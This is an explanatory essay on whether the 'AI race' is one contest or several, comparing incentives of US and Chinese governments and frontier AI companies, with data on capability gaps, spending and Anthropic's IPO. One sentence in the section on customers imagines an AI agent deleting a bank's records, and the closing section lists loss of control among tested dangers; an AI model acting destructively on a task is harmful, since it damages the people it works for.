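# One AI Race or Several: How the Incentives of Governments and Companies Differ

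## Who is competing in AI, and why it is called a race

"AI race" is a common name for the competition to develop the most capable artificial intelligence and to gain from having it. People use the phrase for two sets of competitors. In the company race, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build AI models, release them and sell access to them. In the state race, governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for the military, economic and political advantages that AI may bring. These labels only identify who is competing, and the two races may not be separate, because governments write the rules under which companies buy chips, and companies build most of the technology from which governments hope to gain.

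### What frontier AI takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a chess program, a single general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Developers train such a model by having computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. The finished model is stored as a very large file of these numbers.

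Training requires chips that can do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the best-known designer of these chips, Google designs its own, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both companies' advanced chips. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centers. The largest data centers draw as much electricity as a city, so a company with plenty of money and chips may still have to wait for a grid connection. Skilled people are also scarce. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already described industry groups competing for a limited pool of researchers.

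Few organizations can pay for all of this. Chatham House, a London research institute, puts the 2025 spending of the large US technology companies on data centers, computing and other infrastructure at more than $300 billion, and adds that investors are growing more skeptical that frontier AI will earn the promised returns. The spending continues after training, because answering users' requests takes the same kind of chips.

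### The companies

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot AI. Some have unlikely origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and researchers at Tsinghua University founded Z.ai. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many companies' models. Gul thinks the Chinese companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. If so, the "race with China" includes a race among Chinese companies.

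People disagree about how far the Chinese companies trail, in large part because they measure different things. One method is to count the months since an American company released a model as good as today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar numbers in 2026. In April, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released half a year before.

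Others compare test scores directly and find almost no gap. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed," with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These numbers don't really contradict the others, because a few percentage points on a test that the best models have almost mastered can represent many months of work.

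The choice of test matters just as much, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 91%, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because models that all score above 90% can't be far apart, but developers can also tune a model toward questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found a larger gap on private tests. Models that anyone can download were about 8 to 10 months behind on those and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

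Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how quickly impressions of who is ahead can change. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding, which led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A joint British and American government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the same model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. By late November, the concern was that China was falling behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a lag of up to nine months. The lag probably cannot be estimated more precisely than four to nine months.

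Even that figure needs careful interpretation, because a follower's position depends partly on the leader's. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Axios, the alleged campaigns used millions of exchanges with American models. To the extent that this is true, a short lag doesn't show that the follower would get as far alone, and faster progress by the leader also speeds up the follower.

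### Open weights

Most leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to those servers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai.

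In any AI race, an open-weight model can take customers from a closed one without being better. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and companies and governments can run it in-house, which may matter more to them than the last few months of progress in capability. Developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They can't recall the file, and whoever runs it can strip out the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found that on 70 cybersecurity tasks they matched closed models released four or five months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

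### Chip makers, export controls and governments

Chip makers sell to many of the competitors at once, so they can profit no matter who is ahead. They are also the part of the industry that governments control most. Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring chips, models or know-how abroad. The United States has used them since October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The effect has been uneven. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that Nvidia designed a chip with reduced specifications, the H800, that it could still legally sell in China, and that DeepSeek trained on it. Smugglers have brought in restricted chips, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese-made chips. But DW (2026) connects the controls with Chinese companies' turn to open models built on "good enough" technology,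 which suggests that the controls have changed what these companies try to do even where they haven't stopped them.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to build frontier models itself. They fund research, buy AI for their armed forces and agencies, regulate the companies and control exports. They also track who is ahead. The US plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to test Chinese frontier models and assess "the state of international AI competition," according to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI. Chinese state media follow the gap between the two countries too, though not all of them like calling it a race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers can compete without sliding into permanent confrontation.

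The middle powers are countries with money, talent and some domestic industry but no company at the frontier. Chatham House names the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine as places with growing markets for AI that has both civilian and military uses. Their main constraint is access to investment and to the best infrastructure. They mostly want to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing for a technology they consider vital, rather than to win the race. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how the two leading countries build and govern AI.

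### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why competitors keep going at a speed that worries them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, two developers, A and B, might each choose between slowing down to make their systems safer and racing. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is a better outcome for that developer.

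| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A races either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each although 3 each was possible. Neither has made a mistake, and neither needs to wish the other harm. A promise to slow down doesn't help unless breaking it carries a penalty, because the promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

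Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, which people who call it one don't always check. If two developers racing each other would probably cause a disaster, the 2s in the bottom right corner become 0s, and A does better to slow down when it is sure that B will race. If instead finishing alone is worth less than it looks, and the 4s become 2.5s, A prefers to slow down as long as it trusts B to do the same. We have no reason to assume that two companies selling subscriptions and two governments with nuclear weapons face the same payoffs.

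### How the phrase spread

Talk of an AI race is older than the products most people now associate with it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition between governments or between companies. The number of articles with such descriptions grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. The talk became more concrete as governments published national strategies. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 (World Economic Forum, 2021). In June 2018 Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted an accelerating arms race between key countries. That November Bareis and Katzenbach (2018), in *Global AI race*, compared the strategies of France, the United States and China, and observed that states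 were joining a contest in which Google, Facebook, Baidu and Alibaba were already trying to outbid one another. A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018.

Both competitions sped up in the autumn of 2022, at first for unrelated reasons. In October the US Commerce Department issued its chip controls against China. On November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity led Google and others to rush out rival products. The two competitions merged in January 2025, when people took one company's model as evidence of where the two countries stood. That month DeepSeek released R1, which performed competitively on a fraction of the computing power its American rivals were thought to need. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the chamber that people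 were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite of 1957. In July 2025 President Trump declared at an event called "Winning the AI Race" that America would win it, and the White House published its AI Action Plan.

### One contest or several?

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected at the time that this competition has no clear prize or finish line, whereas the aims of building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon were easy to understand. Chatham House suggests that there may be three parallel races: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It expects China and smaller countries to be better placed in the last two. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress." These sources distinguish races by their goals. Companies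 and governments can pursue the same goals, but distinguishing between them is more relevant to who could slow the competition down.

Whether "AI race" refers to one contest or several determines who has to be included in a slowdown and who has the power to start one. If there is a single race, with each American company in effect competing for the United States, then a law that slows American developers gives up part of a lead over China that may be only four months long, and no slowdown is worth much unless both governments accept it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are mainly competing with each other, then none of them would lose its place relative to the other two under a rule that binds all three equally, and the US government could adopt one without China's agreement. There may also be two races that drive each other, in which case pressure from one could cause an agreement in the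 other to fail.

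## What makes a competition a race, and how races are counted

Most competitions are not races. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers every day, but neither loses much if it improves its bread a month after the other. A competition becomes a race when it meets four conditions:

- The competitors are identifiable.
- The prize depends on the order in which they finish.
- They can tell, at least roughly, who is ahead.
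- They give up something they value in order to go faster.

Competitors may give something up because they have misjudged their situation. For example, two governments may cut corners to finish first because they wrongly believe the winner will get a huge prize.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a narrower definition. They say a government or company races to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its main aim in decisions about frontier AI is to get there before its competitors. By AGI they mean AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They also think a race needs a definite goal, noting that "there is no GDP race." The only goal they find plausible is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate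 the world.

That seems too strict. If a company wins a three-year contract with a bank because it had the best model in March, it has gained from being ahead then, even though the contest continues in April. A finish line is the extreme case, in which everything depends on being ahead at one moment, but competitors may hurry even when much less depends on it.

"Arms race" has an even stricter meaning. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace limited the term to rivalries between comparably strong nations that make their military spending grow by more than 10% a year, when 4 to 5% is normal. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied this definition to AI and found no arms race. The United States spent about $5 billion on AI-related defense research in fiscal year 2020, out of a defense budget of more than $700 billion. Those figures are old, but Wallace also required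 the growth to come from military rivalry, not domestic causes. Most AI investment comes from private companies and little of it goes into weapons, so it can't make an arms race by Wallace's definition, however large it gets.

### Is there a race at all?

Some writers accept that the United States and China compete over AI but deny that they are racing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. They argue that the race to the Moon had a finish line, but countries can keep adding to their military AI capabilities indefinitely. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They think officials who want this should say so instead of talking about "winning."

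They also argue that leads in AI don't last, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, access to the models and researchers who change jobs.

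In an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman also argues that the best model may not take most of the market. His reason is that people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude, and switching is fairly easy. He compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else.

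Furman says that nobody can win the race but that the competitors will be "constantly racing," so he doesn't quite deny that there is one. He also says that being first matters in cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work." It matters for wealth too, because the location of the leading companies determines who gets rich from owning them. These cases meet the condition that the prize depends on finishing order, at least for some users and some owners.

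In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl (2026), a former Pentagon official, objects that the United States and China are not pursuing the same goal. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, which favors the United States in training the largest models. China may do better at spreading cheaper models abroad and at putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl therefore expects each country to lead in different areas.

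Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's April 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, says that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are aiming for AGI. If both accounts are right, some Chinese companies have entered a race that their government has not.

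The no-race view is weakest on what happens if AI speeds up AI research. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and think followers will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But a follower that starts later and then advances at the same rate doesn't catch up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace. Leaks and diminishing returns would both narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much. Even if a lead matters little in ordinary times, it could matter a great deal during those seven months.

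The value of coming first also depends on what the competitors would do to each other. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Roggeveen responds to the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself for long, since it couldn't do so with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War. So a person who thinks the United States and China are in an existential struggle has more reason to see a race than one who thinks they are competing for advantage, even if the two agree about the technology.

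### Racing without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson accept that fear of losing a prize can make competitors behave as though it were real, even if it is an illusion. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which responds by investing more, and this then looks like proof that the race was real all along. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the worry that a rival might turn a lead into a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners, even if they think this unlikely, because they can't rule it out and the loss would be unbearable.

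Some officials already reason this way. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend, and Hegseth was openly accepting less of it in exchange for speed.

Cutting corners does not prove that there is a race, however. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft of its kind.

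*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tried to observe racing directly. It put 338 people in pairs, with each person playing a company that was developing a technology. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The chance was lower for winners who had chosen it in fewer rounds.

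The researchers predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but didn't find it. The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Being behind also went with more unsafe choices when both players had just played safe. But this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another, and it came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed. The experiment also had no group without a rival, and unsafe development paid more in every round whatever the opponent did. It therefore gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and weaker support to the idea in its title.

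Being far behind can also make a competitor give up. Economists have studied this in research races for decades, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites models in which some laggards leapfrog the leader and others become discouraged. This complicates the argument about leaks. If AI knowledge spreads quickly, a leader gains less by hurrying, but its followers never fall far enough behind to have reason to quit, so short leads may keep more competitors racing than long ones would.

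### Counting by prize and by competitor

How many races there are depends on what one counts. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count by prize and arrive at five races between the United States and China. They first set out this list in July 2025:

- The race to innovate, with AGI as the prize.
- The race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, for a military advantage.
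- The race to bring AI into the economy, for higher productivity.
- The race to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centers and technical standards.
- The race to the bottom, in which both countries neglect safety as they hurry.

Not all five races meet the definition above. The race to the bottom has no prize. It is something that may go wrong in the other four, and Kahl and Mitre say the aim should be to avoid it. The economic race may not meet the definition either, because a robot that makes an American factory more productive still does so if a Chinese factory installed one earlier. Being first matters there mainly when the two factories sell to the same customers. Being first matters more in supplying the world with AI technology, because a country that has built its data centers around one supplier's chips may find it expensive to change. David Sacks, then the White House's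 AI czar, said that America wins if 80% of the world uses American technology and loses if 80% uses Chinese technology.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), counts two contests. The United States and China compete for dominance at the frontier, where the loss from being second grows over time. All other countries depend on technology they can't fully control, and they compete for good terms. Späth argues that they can settle for this because open models catch up with closed ones within three to six months and are good enough for most of what a government wants. But if catching up is that easy, it isn't obvious why being second should hurt China so much. Späth answers that frontier models, computing power and talent together decide the struggle for global power. Furman's exception for cybersecurity and espionage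 is a more specific reason, but it would apply to only a small part of what AI does.

Both of these counts list only countries as competitors, so they either leave out the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI or treat it as part of America's effort. Counting by competitor includes that contest. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees "two barely controlled AI races," one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He argues that less intense competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies. If so, the state race is one of the causes of the company race, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would slow both.

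Counting races by competitor is useful for working out who could slow down, but the prizes still matter because they determine what each competitor would give up by doing so.

### Four tests for whether two races are one

Four questions help show whether two contests are the same one. Are the competitors the same? Is the prize the same? Does the same measure show who is ahead? If one stopped, would the other stop too?

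CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* recommends judging companies by revenue and market share, and countries by national income and market share. Using market share for both can mislead, because a company can gain share without its country gaining any. If a large customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the order of the companies may change, but America's share stays the same. The company and country measures move together only when an American company takes market share from a Chinese one.

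The question that matters most is whether one contest would continue if the other stopped. It needs to be asked of each contest, because one may depend on another that doesn't depend on it, as two older cases show.

| | Space race: the superpowers and NASA's contractors | Airliners: Boeing and Airbus and the governments behind them |
|---|---|---|
| **Same competitors?** | No. Contractors competed with other American companies. | Nearly. The governments on each side back one company. |
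| **Same prize?** | No. Contractors wanted contracts, and governments wanted prestige and military standing. | Partly. Companies want profit, and governments want the jobs and exports that come with it. |
| **Same measure?** | No. Contractors counted contracts won, and governments counted firsts in space. | Mostly. Both watch orders and deliveries. |
| **Would stopping one stop the other?** | Ending the governments' contest would end the contractors', but not the reverse. | Ending the companies' contest would end the governments', but not the reverse. |

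In the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union kept trying to "one-up each other's achievements," as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* puts it. Within the United States, companies such as Grumman, which built the lunar lander, bid against one another for NASA's money. NASA was the only customer for a Moon landing. After the United States had won, NASA canceled three of the remaining landings in 1970, and no contractor went to the Moon on its own. If NASA had instead given all the work to a single company in 1962, the contest among contractors would have ended, but the Soviet Union would still have been trying to reach the Moon first. Rival Soviet design bureaus also fought over their country's lunar program, which scattered its resources but didn't end the contest with the United States.

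With airliners, the governments' dispute depended instead on the competition between companies. European governments helped create Airbus in 1970 and lent it money to develop its aircraft. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and the European Union complained in return about American support for Boeing. Each side won part of its case and put tariffs on the other's goods. In June 2021 they agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years, and Boeing and Airbus kept competing for orders as before. If either company had stopped making airliners, however, the governments would have had little left to dispute.

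The same industry shows that companies can race even when none of them is going to win the market for good. After Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, Boeing hurried to respond. In 2011 it chose to update an old design, as the 737 MAX, instead of building the new aircraft it had been considering. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee that investigated the crashes listed the pressure to compete with the new Airbus among the causes.

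Neither case is a close match for AI. Grumman couldn't sell lunar landers to anyone but NASA, whereas AI companies have private customers and investors who might keep them going if governments lost interest. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, while at least three American companies compete at the AI frontier. An American official who wants to beat China may not care which of them does it, though the companies care a great deal.

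### Three thought experiments

Nobody can run the stopping test on AI, but imagining three cases makes it clearer what evidence to look for.

Suppose every Chinese developer abandoned frontier AI and the US government could be sure of it. If there is one race, American companies should slow down, since they would have won. If the company race is separate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would carry on, since each would still face two strong rivals. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) supports the second prediction, describing the real race to AGI as one "between predominantly US-headquartered companies." The rush that followed ChatGPT also supports it, since the rival that alarmed Google was American. Ferguson's argument implies that the company race would continue, but at a slower pace. The US government would probably change more than the companies. According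 to Transformer, Axios reporters heard about China in every background conversation with President Biden's senior team. Without Chinese competition, officials would lose their most common argument against regulation.

If all American AI companies merged, which the government might want anyway as a national project, the new company would have no American rival to beat to a release. Any remaining hurry would have to come from competition with China, pressure from investors or the company's own ambitions. How long it tested a finished model before release would be a better sign of that change than its speed, since with everyone's chips and researchers it might advance faster without taking any extra risk. A sharp rise in testing time would show that domestic competition had been keeping it short, while no change would show that this competition had mattered less than the companies tend to say.

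**All companies pause, but governments do not.** Suppose companies everywhere stopped training more capable models while governments remained free to act. The frontier would stop advancing at first, because companies build the frontier models. Much of the race between states could continue with existing models, which armed forces could spend years adopting. Späth describes how the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. The United States and China could also keep competing to sell chips and data centers abroad. The length of the pause would depend on how long Washington and Beijing tolerated it. If either ordered its companies to resume, or took over their data centers and continued the work itself, then companies can't end the race on their own, even if all of them agree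 to.

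## What drives and restrains AI companies

If a frontier company slowed down alone, its sales would probably suffer first, and those sales have been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026, to an annual rate of over $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025 and reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, passing OpenAI's.

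Customers can leave about as quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its recent standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing required before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to several unpopular versions of its Opus model, problems with data retention in its Fable model, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If switching is as easy as Furman says, no company can count on keeping its customers.

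Most of this competition is among American companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Chinese open-weight models may still push American prices down, since a model can be popular without earning its developer much. But when Anthropic loses a large contract, it most likely loses to OpenAI or Google.

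### How quickly a lead loses value

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

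The cost of achieving a given test score drops by 66% per quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. If that is right, a company that spends three extra months testing a finished model loses the months when it could have charged the most. I wouldn't put a number on the loss, because customers pay for more than test scores, and some of the price cuts may come from companies selling at a loss to win business.

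First place also changes hands quickly. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. A year later the top models were nearly tied. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic was first and OpenAI fourth, only 22 points apart, which means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

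Such small gaps could make companies hurry less, since customers who can't tell models apart will choose by price and reliability. Stanford HAI sees competition moving toward both. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that a company can't hold its market with a model that stays the same, because models that run on a home computer catch up within a year. The company has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better connections to its customers' software.

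Anthropic has given investors another reason for speed. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning that its AI would build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. On this view a lead would grow instead of fading, but a company that expects either outcome has reason to hurry.

### Paying for chips in advance

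Developers have to commit to chips and data centers long before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling (You 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

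The spending promised for later years is much larger. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. The spending through 2030 averages over $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. Most of its customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. Because its bills are fixed and these customers are free to leave, Anthropic can't easily afford a year without growth.

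It is hard to say whether Anthropic loses money. For 2025, Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" company projection of a $5.2 billion loss, before interest, taxes and similar items, on $4.5 billion of revenue. For the third quarter of 2026, Rubio-Licht gives a net loss of $23.3 billion and attributes it largely to computing. But computing came to $10 billion and revenue to $17 billion, so computing can't explain a loss of that size. Mowshowitz's explanation for an earlier loss of about $80 billion probably applies here too. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the notes' increase in value as a loss. By his count, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

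Anthropic isn't about to run out of money, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing. The pressure on Anthropic comes from the bills it has already agreed to pay, and will probably increase as they come due. Even the companies that finance much of the industry are stretched. Epoch AI projected in June that by the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together be spending more on infrastructure than their operations brought in.

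### Share prices, researchers and missions

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At one point that day, investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

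In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argues that even executives who sincerely want to slow down face strong market pressure not to. AI shares fell in September after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. A lower share price puts pressure on a listed company even if shareholders don't vote out its chief executive, because it makes raising money more expensive and employees' shares worth less.

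Those employees are few and hard to replace. Epoch AI calculated in May that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any big listed technology company. A dozen good researchers who leave for a rival may take knowledge worth far more than their salaries. Shares help to keep employees, especially when they can sell some. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Researchers probably also prefer to work where the best models and the most chips are, which gives companies another reason not to fall behind. But some researchers chose their employer because it promised to be careful, so a company can also lose people by hurrying.

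Founders' missions don't always restrain them either. Willison (2026) found in Anthropic's Delaware filings that its 2021 charter committed it to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." The company later changed this wording to humanity's "long term benefit." A founder can believe in that goal and still want to go fast. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone will. A founder who shares this belief and thinks rivals are less careful will see staying ahead as a duty, and it is also profitable.

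### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers restrain companies most directly when they can see a fault. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank can move its work to another company's model the same week. This gives developers good reason to make models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, but much less reason to worry about harm to people who aren't customers.

The law is supposed to deal with that harm by letting victims sue. But a company's owners have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than the money they put in, while their possible profits have no such limit. Someone who bought ten Anthropic shares at the offer price can lose $830, however much damage the company does. The company itself can pay only until it has nothing left. A lawsuit over a few billion dollars would therefore hurt its owners, but once the damage exceeds everything the company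 owns, they lose the same amount whether it is twice what the company owns or a thousand times as much. The damage the company can't pay for is external harm, which falls on people other than those who made the decision and barely enters the company's accounts.

A global catastrophe would harm a company's owners and executives just as much if a rival caused it as if their own company did. Fear of a catastrophe therefore restrains a company only if its managers think slowing down would make one less likely, and many think a rival would take their place.

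Anthropic's share offering shows how little ordinary financial disclosure covers harm to people other than investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The omission isn't surprising, since the law requires a prospectus to protect people who buy shares. Mowshowitz also found only a brief mention of existential risk and thinks the company played down the danger. Before the filing, *The State of AI* had observed that talk of extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had helped set it apart from its competitors. Executives have to be more careful in a prospectus, because they sign it and investors can sue over it.

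Regulation can give companies a reason to prevent harm to others before it happens, through fines or a ban on releasing a model. Some companies say they want this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that outside experts test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

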